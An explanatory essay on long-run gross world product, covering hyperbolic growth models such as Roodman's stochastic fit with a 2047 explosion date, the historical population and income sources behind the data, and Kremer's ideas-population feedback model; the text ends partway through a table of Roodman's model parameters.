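# Fitting stochastic explosive-growth models to long-run gross world product

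## Why long-run growth data seem to point to infinity

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything people produce in the world in a year, adjusted for inflation. Economic historians have made rough estimates of it going back to 10,000 BCE and earlier, and over that span the world economy grew faster in percentage terms as it became larger. Since 1960 a small number of researchers have fitted equations to this record, or to the similar one for world population. The equations often fit well, but many of them, when extended forward, give infinite output (or infinitely many people) at a definite date, often in the present century.

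The most developed of these exercises is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) by David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Roodman treats GWP as a growth process subject to random shocks, and his preferred version puts the median date of infinite output at 2047. He does not expect output ever to become infinite. He asks why a simple description of the past should lead to that projection, and how much of the projection is worth keeping without the infinity.

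### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. The doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. Something growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and at 3.5% it doubles in about 20.

One short equation covers most of what follows:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. If B is zero, y^B is always 1 and the growth rate stays at s. The economy then grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate, with a constant doubling time. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows at a higher percentage rate. For the growth rate to double, output has to double if B = 1 and quadruple if B = 0.5.

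Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises with size. Not all superexponential growth reaches infinity in finite time. For example, a quantity whose growth rate rises exponentially over time doubles faster and faster but is still finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth, the special case in which the growth rate is proportional to a positive power of the level, does reach infinity in finite time. The equation here produces hyperbolic growth when B is above zero.

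The algebra is brief. The growth rate is the yearly increase dy/dt divided by y, so the equation amounts to dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Now consider the quantity y^(−B), which gets smaller as output gets larger. By the chain rule it changes at the rate −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt, and after substituting for dy/dt all the powers of y cancel, leaving −sB. So y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year. Anything that falls at a constant speed hits zero at a definite time, and if t_c stands for that time, then y^(−B) = sB(t_c − t), or

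y = (sB(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

As t approaches t_c, the bracket shrinks to zero, so its negative power grows without limit. If output starts at y₀ at time zero, t_c equals y₀^(−B)/(sB). In such a model, the explosion is the moment when output becomes infinite, and t_c is the explosion date.

For example, we can compare two economies that both start at size 1 and initially grow at 1% a year, one with B = 0 and the other with B = 1.

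| Output reaches | Year, if B = 0 | Length of that doubling | Year, if B = 1 | Length of that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 69 years | 50 | 50 years |
| 4 | 139 | 69 years | 75 | 25 years |
| 8 | 208 | 69 years | 87.5 | 12.5 years |
| 16 | 277 | 69 years | 93.75 | 6.25 years |
| 1,024 | 693 | 69 years | 99.9 | 0.1 years |

With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … approaches 100, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first hundred years. With a smaller scale effect, doubling times shrink more slowly (at B = 0.5, each is about 71% as long as the one before), but they still add up to a finite number, so the explosion still happens, only later.

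The solution also implies that the time left before the explosion is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. An economy growing at 1% a year with B = 0.5 has 200 years left.

### The historical pattern

On Roodman's figures the world produced about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in dollars of 1990, and $73.6 trillion in 2019. That is roughly fifteen and a half doublings. The first of them took up about half of the twelve thousand years. Interpolating between his estimates gives these doubling times:

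| Starting year | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | about 6,000 |
| 1 CE | 78 | about 1,100 |
| 1500 | 274 | about 260 |
| 1820 | 741 | about 60 |
| 1950 | 5,318 | about 15 |
| 2000 | 36,806 | 19 |

No single exponential curve can come close to fitting this. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a different series that goes further back, and finds growth rates that span five orders of magnitude. In that series, doubling the size of the economy multiplied the absolute yearly increase by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, whereas exponential growth would have multiplied it by 2. In the notation above, B lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

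The graph that has persuaded most people plots the logarithm of output against the logarithm of the years remaining until t_c. The hyperbolic solution is a straight line on these axes, because taking logarithms gives log y = constant − (1/B) × log(t_c − t). Dates 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before t_c are equally spaced on the horizontal axis. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language companion to his paper, plots GWP this way with 2047 as the chosen date, and the points lie close to a line for the whole twelve thousand years. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. Extended to the right, the line passes $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. Output on the line rises about sixtyfold each time the remaining time shrinks tenfold, and since this can happen any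 number of times before 2047, projected output grows without limit.

The points on that graph fall on a line only if the axis counts back from a suitable date, so whoever draws it must first choose the date. The choice hardly affects the ancient end of the graph but matters a great deal at the modern end. Replacing 2047 with 2100 puts the year 1 CE 2,099 years before the chosen date instead of 2,046, a small relative change, but puts 2019 81 years before it instead of 28. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog essay that plots doubling times on a similar axis, counts back from 2020 and admits that the year is arbitrary. The essay also suggests plotting the speed of growth against the size of the economy, which removes dates from the graph and still shows the acceleration.

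Growth has slowed recently: in the table, output doubled in about 15 years from 1950 but took 19 from 2000. Slate Star Codex says doubling times stopped shrinking around 1960, and AI Impacts also finds that growth has decelerated over the last half-century. That is a very short period compared with twelve thousand years, and growth is still extraordinarily fast. But the equation requires growth to keep speeding up as output rises, and output has risen more than tenfold since 1950.

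### The steady-growth forecast

Professional forecasters of the world economy usually start from the frontier, the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes, rather than from 10,000 BCE. They usually take the United States to represent it. American output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration.

World growth then has three parts: frontier growth, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. Catch-up can be very fast but is temporary, as it was in Japan. Population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100 even in the high variant of the United Nations projections that Roodman used. Together, these parts suggest that world economic growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman considers this forecast reasonable and set out to test it.

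Official projections have, if anything, become gloomier since. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, updated its long-run scenarios in 2025. In the central scenario, potential growth (growth in what the economy can produce at normal capacity) falls from about 2.9% now to 2.1% in the early 2040s and about 1.3% in the second half of the century, as the working-age population grows more slowly and emerging economies have less catching up left to do (Guillemette, *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation*, 2025). Actual growth was 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

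Economists forecast only modestly faster growth when they assume advanced AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey run from October 2025 to February 2026, asked 69 economists about American growth. Their median forecast for 2050 was 2.5% a year. On the assumption that by 2030 AI outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, the median rose to 3.5%, and their 80% range for 2050 was 1% to 7%.

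None of this resembles a hyperbola. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a later Open Philanthropy report, compares two extrapolations. The growth rate of GWP took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. In the "explosive growth story", that pattern continues and growth reaches 30% within a few decades, whereas in the "standard story" the frontier trend continues and 2100 looks much like today, only richer. Davidson also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average to 2100. He notes that the organisers had given respondents growth figures for 1900–2000 but no earlier data. It is hard to know how much this affected the answers, but it can't have encouraged anyone to think about acceleration.

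### Inside and outside views

Roodman frames the disagreement with a distinction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed for forecasting. Forecasters who take an inside view reason from the details of the case, while those who take an outside view ignore most of those details and look at how similar cases turned out.

The standard illustration is one of Kahneman's own failures. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recounts assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of good progress, the members estimated how long the rest would take. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum specialist how other such teams had fared. The specialist replied that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Yet the specialist's own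 estimate, made moments earlier, had been in line with everyone else's. Collins reports in *The outside view* that the book took eight years and no one ever used it.

For the world economy, the inside view is the argument about frontier growth, catch-up and population. The outside view asks how often, and by how much, growth has changed in the past. The analogy with the textbook is loose, because Kahneman's specialist could draw on a number of separate teams, whereas there is one world economy and the "similar cases" are earlier stretches of its history. A forecaster has to choose which stretches count. Two centuries of steady American growth are past statistics too, so extrapolating them is also a kind of outside view, based on a shorter record. Davidson relies on the standard story for the near future, where its data are more recent and more reliable, and gives the longer record more weight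 the further ahead he looks. That seems sensible, but it depends on a judgement about which past to trust, which can't be settled from the data.

Roodman uses a model to get base rates from a single history. Fitted to the whole GWP series, the model gives a range of outcomes for growth from any starting level, which a forecaster can compare with the 2.5% forecast. He suggests that we might learn something from where this outside view and the forecast disagree, but he does not argue that the outside view should win.

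The prediction of infinity remains a problem. Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s shaped the standard theory of growth, was dismissive of such models, remarking that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". The same equation led to an embarrassing forecast in 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used it to predict that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Roodman accepts that the prediction is impossible but denies that this makes the model worthless. Newton's mechanics also fails near the speed of light, yet it works perfectly well for trains. Before growth becomes infinite, something the model leaves out must take over, perhaps the time that inventions need to spread or a shortage of natural resources.

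How early it takes over is the harder question, and most of what people care about happens well before t_c. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year, which is a finite rate, unlike the explosion in the equation. With a scale effect of 0.5, growth would go from 3% to 30% by the time output had risen a hundredfold. Even a reader who dismisses the infinity entirely may want to know whether the first part of that rise is plausible. Roodman takes the fit as a sign of direction and of instability, because a system whose growth rate rises with its own size could speed up a great deal, or could destroy something it depends on and collapse.

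## How ten thousand years of world output are reconstructed

The long-run GWP series consists of estimates, and nobody kept accounts for most of the period it covers. Before the Second World War, only ten countries had official figures for national income. For earlier dates, researchers estimate population and average output per person, then multiply the two.

### Population times income

No single source covers the whole span, so Roodman combines several. For dates before 10,000 BCE, he takes population from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by Edward Deevey, which gives 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. From 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, he relies on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For later dates, he uses figures from Angus Maddison, an economic historian who compiled income and population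 statistics for the whole world, and finally from the United Nations.

Incomes come almost entirely from Maddison, who gives world averages for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500, and for more frequent dates after that. Maddison expresses them in 1990 "international" dollars, converting currencies at rates that keep purchasing power equal rather than at market exchange rates. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes $400 a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

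| Period | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10,000 BCE | Deevey | $400 (assumption) |
| 10,000 BCE | McEvedy and Jones | $400 (assumption) |
| After 10,000 BCE, to 1400 CE | McEvedy and Jones | Maddison for 1 CE and 1000 CE, interpolation for the rest |
| 1500 to 2010 | Maddison | Maddison, with later revisions for Western Europe |
| After 2010 | United Nations | Maddison's last figure plus International Monetary Fund growth rates |

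Deevey's numbers are the least reliable. The economist Robin Hanson called them "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer estimates, but Roodman found the replacements no better. One, by Kenneth Weiss, gives half a million people for the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, although Weiss's assumption of 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres implies 9.65 million. The other is based on genetic evidence of a population bottleneck, so it estimates only the number of people who were ancestors of those now living. The preferred fit leaves out all these dates, so the dispute matters mainly for fits that go back a million years.

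### The figure for 1000 BCE

The estimate for 1000 BCE illustrates the method. The *Atlas* puts the world's population in that year at 50 million. No income estimate exists for that year, so Roodman works from the nearest dates that have one, which are 10,000 BCE (4 million people at the assumed $400) and 1 CE (168 million people at Maddison's $467). Between those dates, he assumes that the logarithm of income rises in proportion to the logarithm of population, so every doubling of population raises income by the same percentage.

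Going from 4 million people to 168 million takes about 5.4 doublings, and going from 4 million to 50 million takes about 3.6, or 67.6% of the way. Income must therefore have covered the same share of its own logarithmic distance:

income in 1000 BCE = 400 × (467/400)^0.676 ≈ $444

Fifty million people at $444 each produce $22.2 billion, and that is the figure in the series.

Under this rule, doubling the population raises income per person by only about 3%. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population rises 42-fold and income per person rises 17%, so population accounts for 96% of the growth in output, measured in logarithms. Output over this period is a constant times population raised to the power 1.04, so fitting a growth equation to it means fitting the equation to a population series.

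The preferred fit uses 36 observations, 21 of them from before 1500. Of the income figures used for those 21, one is the assumed $400, two are Maddison's, and the other 18 are interpolated.

The rule also behaves differently in each interval, because it has to pass through Maddison's figures. Maddison has average income falling from $467 to $453 between 1 CE and 1000 CE while population grew, so within that millennium the rule gives slightly lower income for a larger population. After 1000 the relation turns sharply positive. The *Atlas* has world population falling from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, the century of the Black Death, so the rule lowers income from $551 to $541. But historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the plague, because the survivors had more land each and could ask more for their labour. Roodman acknowledges this problem. His table has a separate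 column for France, his stand-in for the most advanced economies. From 1280 that column draws on wages and prices in documents such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral, and it shows income per person rising by 26% between 1300 and 1400.

### De Long's incomes and the problem of new goods

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a researcher's note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, identifies only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth by something close to best practice: Maddison's, now continued by the Maddison Project, and *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998), by the Berkeley economist J. Bradford De Long. De Long's population figures come from the economist Michael Kremer, who took his figures for 10,000 BCE onwards from the same *Atlas*, so almost all the difference between the two series before 1500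 is in income per person.

De Long estimates ancient incomes from ancient population growth, using a relation found in later data. Between 1820 and the Second World War, Maddison's estimates of world income per person rose almost linearly with the growth rate of world population, by $1,165 for each extra percentage point of annual growth. Thomas Malthus's theory of population offers a reason. If food limits population, people who live further above subsistence will raise more surviving children.

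De Long then made a second, much larger adjustment. Maddison values past goods at recent prices, which ignores the things people in the past could not buy at any price. De Long writes that he would be extremely unhappy to receive his present income if he could spend it only on kinds of goods that existed before 1800, yet by Maddison's method he would be no poorer. In some growth models, true output is purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. De Long judged that about three-quarters of world spending goes on commodities that did not exist in 1800. If only a quarter of today's range existed then, the usual figures omit a fourfold gain, so he added one to his series. He calls the choice somewhat arbitrary and also publishes a version without the adjustment, which AI Impacts used.

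The table compares the incomes, in dollars of 1990.

| Year | Roodman | De Long, without new goods | De Long, with new goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 400 | 344 | 93 |
| 1 CE | 467 | 404 | 109 |
| 1000 | 453 | 494 | 133 |
| 1300 | 551 | 331 | 89 |
| 1400 | 541 | 476 | 128 |
| 1500 | 625 | 512 | 138 |
| 1950 | 2,104 | 2,138 | 1,622 |

The new-goods adjustment divides every figure before 1800 by the same number, so it doesn't change growth rates in that period. Between 1800 and 2000, it raises the average growth of world output from about 2.0% to 2.7% a year.

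Roodman rejects both steps. His main objection to the income estimates is that the relation comes from the wrong period. In the nineteenth century, population growth sped up as incomes rose above subsistence, and it is doubtful that the same slope held in the millennia when the food supply limited population. He also found oddities in how De Long smoothed population growth. De Long averaged three neighbouring intervals whatever their length, so the income for 1 CE gives equal weight to the two centuries before that date, the 13 years after it and the 186 years after that. The averaging also makes the income for 1400 depend on population growth as late as 1600. This is why De Long's incomes rise between 1340 and 1400, as they probably should, even though population fell.

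Maddison's later estimates of world incomes in the first millennium provide a partial test of De Long's method. In Maddison's estimates, income per person dips between 1 CE and 1000 CE, then rises to $566 by 1500 ($625 with the revisions for Western Europe). De Long's method gives a large rise in the first millennium and a small one afterwards. This discrepancy is evidence against De Long only to the extent that Maddison's early figures are reliable, and they also rest partly on assumption. According to De Long, Maddison preferred to assume that from 1500 to 1820 income per person did not grow in Asia and Africa, grew 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grew 0.2% a year in Western Europe.

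Roodman objects that the argument for adjusting output to reflect new goods also applies before 1800. In many places products became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and an adjustment that begins with the Industrial Revolution adds an extra bend to the curve at that point. Since he can't measure the earlier gains, he makes no adjustment for any period. This treats every period the same way, but it sets the gain from new goods at zero throughout. If variety grew faster in the last two centuries than before, as seems likely, his series understates how much growth has accelerated.

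### Where the population figures come from

Estimates of ancient output depend almost entirely on population estimates, so the reconstruction relies on the *Atlas* more than on any other source. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and the two were frank about their methods: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For the Maghreb, they admit that they have nothing to base a calculation on before the nineteenth century. For Burma, they mention a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. They still give population figures for both places, and Burma's begin in 400 BCE.

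Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, reconstructs how they estimated missing populations. Where a census existed, they worked backwards from it. Where they lacked data, they often assumed a country grew at the same rate as a neighbour they thought similar (they give Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900), or guessed how many people its kind of economy could feed. The resulting growth figures are suspiciously round. Population exactly doubles between 1 CE and 1000 CE in 35% of countries, and the change over that millennium is a multiple of 50% in 63% of them.

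Where better evidence exists, it shows that the growth rates can be badly wrong. For England and Wales, E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the reliable census of 1841 and worked back to 1541 using estimates of births, deaths and migration. They found that population shrank by 0.07% a year between 1650 and 1700, whereas the *Atlas* has it growing by 0.26% a year.

For anyone fitting curves, the most worrying passage in the *Atlas* is McEvedy and Jones's defense of their world total for 1 CE. Their total was 100 million below the accepted figure for 1000 CE, and they thought this an advantage because it better fit the exponentially rising curve that, they believed, everyone accepted as the best description of population growth. A researcher who finds a smooth rising curve in these data is therefore, to some extent, recovering what McEvedy and Jones expected to see. Similarly, Maddison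 adopted their African figures because McEvedy and Jones had assumed "a more dynamic growth process" than the alternatives.

Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries, and part of his criticism doesn't apply to a world total. The total doesn't depend on how later economists divided African regions into modern states. Independent errors about individual countries also partly cancel, but the *Atlas* contains many errors that come from shared assumptions, and those don't cancel.

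Agreement among sources isn't strong evidence that the estimates are accurate either. Roodman notes that estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but explains that this consensus grew as authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. De Long also observed that the estimates are close, and added that this doesn't mean they are correct, "just that they are the same". Maddison used the *Atlas* extensively for dates before 1500 and, by Guinnane's count, changed only 23% of its country figures for the year 1000, though some changes were large, such as doubling the population of Peru.

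In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE and concluded that they all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman's series has the same population figures for those dates, which account for seven of his 36 observations.

### How large the errors might be

The only systematic error ranges come from HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which Dutch researchers built to map past land use, partly for climate modellers. For 10,000 BCE, Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, give a population of 4.4 million, with a range from under 10,000 to 8.9 million. Roodman reports their ranges for other dates:

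| Date | Range around the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2000 | ±1% |
| 1900 | ±5% |
| 1700 | ±25% |
| 1 CE | ±75% |
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% |

The range for 1 CE is much wider than the 30% by which published totals typically disagree, as one would expect if their authors were copying one another. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues attach no probability to the ranges, so they can't be read as 95% confidence intervals. The ranges also cover only population, so they leave out any error in income.

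Roodman weights each observation in the fit by 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is its range expressed as a fraction. A figure for 2000 gets a weight of nearly 1, one for 1 CE gets 0.47, and one for 10,000 BCE gets 0.33. His justification, which he calls rough, assumes that errors at neighbouring dates are independent. That assumption is hard to reconcile with figures that McEvedy and Jones chose partly because they lay on a curve.

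Roodman uses the error ranges from HYDE but not its population figures. HYDE's figures for years before 1950 come largely from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and a third history that seems to be copied from a fourth, and he sees no sign that the compilers added new information about population totals. They did interpolate, to give even coverage of dates and places. A climate modeller may need a number for every century, but the extra points are harmful to someone studying growth. If a researcher draws a line between two guesses and reads nine more values off it, a statistical program treats them all as eleven separate observations that fit steady growth perfectly. The 18 interpolated incomes in Roodman's own series are open to the same objection, though less so, because income moves so little before 1 CE that population drives nearly all the change in output.

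### Radiocarbon dates and recent releases

Archaeology offers a check that doesn't depend on the *Atlas*. People leave behind charcoal, bones and seeds, which laboratories can date by their radioactive carbon. If more people leave more remains, the number of dated finds from each century is a rough index of population. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016) applies this idea worldwide and estimates long-term population growth of 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years. The rate was the same for societies taking up farming as for foragers living at the same time.

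The *Atlas* implies almost the same average growth rate, 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, but its population grows by only 0.004% a year before 5000 BCE and by 0.07% a year afterward. If the true rate was close to 0.04% throughout, much of the acceleration in the ancient part of the series did not happen.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the radiocarbon record. Garfinkel gathered several regional studies and concluded that the best-grounded data available conflict at least weakly with a growth rate that rises in proportion to the size of the economy. But he also gave about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon studies are close to useless for settling the question. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to him at length, expected not to trust them at all for measuring changes in growth while people were changing how they lived and what they made. A farming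 village and a foraging band of the same size leave different rubbish, so the record is least reliable around the adoption of farming, when a change in growth would be most interesting. Older material has also had longer to decay, which by itself makes a population look as if it grew.

The standard databases have changed since 2020, mostly in their modern parts. HYDE reached version 3.5 in June 2025, with the release of Klein Goldewijk's *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*. According to the Dutch Colonial Environmental History Network's *Datasets*, versions since 3.3 (2023) include radiocarbon dates for the beginning of farming in Eurasia. These dates help to show when farming began in each area, but they are not population counts.

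The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023) continues Maddison's work for 169 countries up to 2022. For 13 countries, it adds income estimates going back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports pockets of growth before 1820 but no acceleration of the world economy until after that date. If that refers to income per person, Roodman's series is similar: $625 in 1500, $712 in 1820 and $2,104 in 1950. Growth in total output sped up earlier because population growth did.

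In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, the paper that accompanies the 2023 release, Bolt and van Zanden also examine how income estimates depend on the choice of benchmark year, a problem that newer sources can't remove. To compare incomes across countries, a researcher has to fix relative price levels in a benchmark year and then project each country's income backwards using its growth rates. Benchmarks from 1990 and 2011 give different incomes for the distant past, and each has its own biases.

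None of this has produced new world totals for antiquity. The world GDP series at Our World in Data, last updated in July 2026, begins in 1 CE and still lists Maddison's 2010 database among its sources.

### What the errors do to the scale effect

Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives log(growth rate) = log s + B × log y. On a graph of log growth rate against log output, B is the slope of the line, so an error biases B if it tilts the line.

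Multiplying every figure in the series by the same number does not tilt it. All the growth rates stay the same and the whole line moves sideways, which changes s but not B. Using the wrong value for the dollar would therefore do no harm. An error that gets steadily larger towards the past is different. If ancient output was really lower than the series has it, the world grew faster in early times than the record shows, and the fitted B is too high. If ancient output was higher, B is too low. (Roodman shifts the ancient data both ways as a test, and B moves as expected but not very far.)

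Correcting for missing new goods could raise or lower B. Adding De Long's fourfold gain raises modern growth rates, which steepens the line, but it also widens the range of output over which growth rose, which flattens it.

Independent random errors mostly add noise, though they also tend to pull B towards zero. Guinnane summarises the textbook result: random error in the quantity being explained only makes an estimate less precise, whereas random error in an explanatory variable shrinks its coefficient. Here output is the explanatory variable and is also used to calculate the growth being explained. If the figure for one date is too high, the economy looks too large at that date and its later growth looks too slow, so large size is associated with slow growth. The effect is limited because output rises about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, while the likely errors are about a factor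 of two.

Smoothing hides real ups and downs. A model that uses smoothed data to estimate the size of random shocks will therefore produce too low an estimate, and its stated margins of error will be too narrow. Smoothing needn't raise or lower B.

The population figure for 1 CE deserves particular caution because so much depends on it. The next table gives average yearly growth in world population, first using the figures in Roodman's series and then with the 168 million for 1 CE raised or lowered. Both altered values are well within the HYDE range.

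| Period | As recorded | 1 CE raised by half | 1 CE cut by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.037% | 0.041% | 0.030% |
| 1 CE to 1500 | 0.064% | 0.037% | 0.110% |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 1820 to 1950 | 0.68% | 0.68% | 0.68% |

If the population in 1 CE was 50% higher than estimated, the acceleration between the first two periods disappears. Christiano made the same point in his reply to Garfinkel and conceded that an error this large would make it impossible to infer anything about growth from those centuries. If McEvedy and Jones chose too low a figure for 1 CE in order to get a rising curve, some of the acceleration in their data isn't real.

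The lower half of the table is the main defence of the long-run pattern because it hardly depends on ancient data. Growth after 1500 was several times faster than the average before it, and no plausible error in the early figures can change that, because even low growth rates compound to enormous increases over thousands of years. If population had always grown at 0.27% a year, as it did from 1500 to 1820, the 438 million people alive in 1500 would have descended from a single couple living around 5600 BCE. Growth must have been far slower for most of the past, even if nobody can say how much slower in any particular millennium.

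Garfinkel accepts that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he denies that the evidence shows this increase continued an older trend. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky defends the accelerating pattern, but only as a reasonable and ambiguous fit to the data. Christiano thinks that throwing out the figures for 1 CE to 1500 removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and also one of the main pieces against it, since growth in that period was slower than a smoothly accelerating model predicts.

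That leaves the centuries after 1500 as the main source of evidence, but the data for them are also unreliable. Garfinkel says that population figures for most of the world are still guesses well into this period, and recalls that as late as the 1970s estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%. He is confident that the world grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but not about the shape of the curve in between, which B is meant to estimate.

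## The feedback loop that would make growth accelerate

Since the early records are so weak, confidence that B is above zero has to come partly from theory. Economists reason that people have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history extra output fed extra people, who had more ideas.

The loop depends on the non-rivalry of ideas, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. Davidson gives the example of a solar panel design, which one factory can adopt without stopping another from doing so, whereas a machine or a worker can only be in one place at a time. If a country doubles its factories and workers, it can double its output without any new ideas, because the new factories can use the old designs. If its technology doubles too, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

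### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, reduces the loop to three short equations. In the first, output y depends on technology A and population P, while the amount of land stays fixed:

y = A × P^α

The exponent α is below 1 because extra people on the same land add less and less output. If α is 2/3, doubling the population raises output by 59%, so income per person falls by about a fifth.

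The next equation applies Malthus's theory. Kremer assumes that population rises or falls immediately to keep income per person, which is A × P^(α−1), at a subsistence level m. Rearranging gives

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

When α is 2/3, the outer exponent is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same income per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

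Finally, Kremer assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. Since everyone can use every invention, the growth rate of technology is g × P, where g measures research productivity per person. Combining the three equations gives

growth rate of P = (g/(1−α)) × P

This is the hyperbolic growth equation with B = 1, applied to population. Output follows the same equation because income per person is fixed at m, so output is m times the population.

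Only the feedback from people to ideas makes a larger population grow faster. If technology improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, the number of people would grow exponentially, and animal populations that run short of food grow more slowly as they get larger. Kremer finds in the world population figures that growth sped up as population rose, until recent decades.

One objection is that China and India had enormous populations but did not lead the world in invention in modern times. Kremer gives two answers. The first is that the relevant population is everyone whose ideas can reach a place, however slowly. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it makes better use of technology from everywhere, and the size of its own population matters little. The second is that poor people may have less opportunity to invent. If so, an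 accidental rise in population could reduce invention by lowering incomes, but if land's share of output is one third, this would happen only if research productivity rose faster than the cube of income. Over the long run, population rises because technology has improved, so income doesn't fall and the loop still works.

Regions with no contact offer a better test. Kremer compared five of them, and Davidson reports that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Two unrelated rankings of five regions would match 1 time in 120. But the comparison can't show that population was the cause, since large regions have other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

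### When ideas get harder to find

Each invention may not improve technology by the same percentage for ever. Kremer also considers a more general equation, proposed by the economist Charles Jones:

yearly increase in A = g × P × A^φ

Here φ measures how existing technology affects research. Setting φ to 1 gives Kremer's simple model. If φ is zero, each invention adds the same absolute amount, so the percentage gain shrinks as technology advances. If φ is negative, even the absolute gains shrink.

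After substituting the Malthusian link between technology and population, the scale effect becomes

B = 1 − (1−α)(1−φ)

Land's share of output is 1−α. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate, and also gives an example that includes capital in production and sets land's share at 0.1. The table shows what each share implies.

| Returns parameter φ | B if land's share is 1/3 | B if land's share is 0.1 |
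|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| −3 | −0.33 | 0.60 |
| −9 | −2.33 | 0 |

Growth can accelerate even though research gets harder. Each improvement in technology may be smaller than the last, but it allows the population to grow, and more people do more research. The less production depends on land, the more people a given improvement supports, and the harder research can become before growth stops accelerating.

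The population data could also fit a model in which technological progress depends on existing technology but not on population. With α at 2/3, φ would have to be about 4. Kremer rejects this model because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which would have multiplied its growth rate by eight, and no comparable increase occurred.

### Roodman's model with every input fed by output

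Roodman extends the loop beyond people and ideas. In his illustrative model, output comes from technology A, capital K (such as machines and buildings), population P, human capital H (such as education and skills) and natural resources R:

y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3 × R^0.1

Multiplying powers of the inputs in this way is known as Cobb-Douglas production. A 1% increase in capital, for example, raises output by about 0.3%. Roodman holds natural resources fixed at 1. Each of the other inputs grows through reinvested output and loses a fixed percentage a year to depreciation, which for population means deaths:

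yearly change in an input = s × A^φ × y − depreciation

Each input has its own investment rate s and its own φ, which allows technology to make investment in that input more or less productive.

| Input | Investment rate s | Effect of technology φ | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.025 | −0.5 | 0.1% |
| Capital | 0.25 | 0 | 3% |
| Population | 0.20 | −0.1 | 2% |
| Human capital | 0.04 | 0.1 | 2% |

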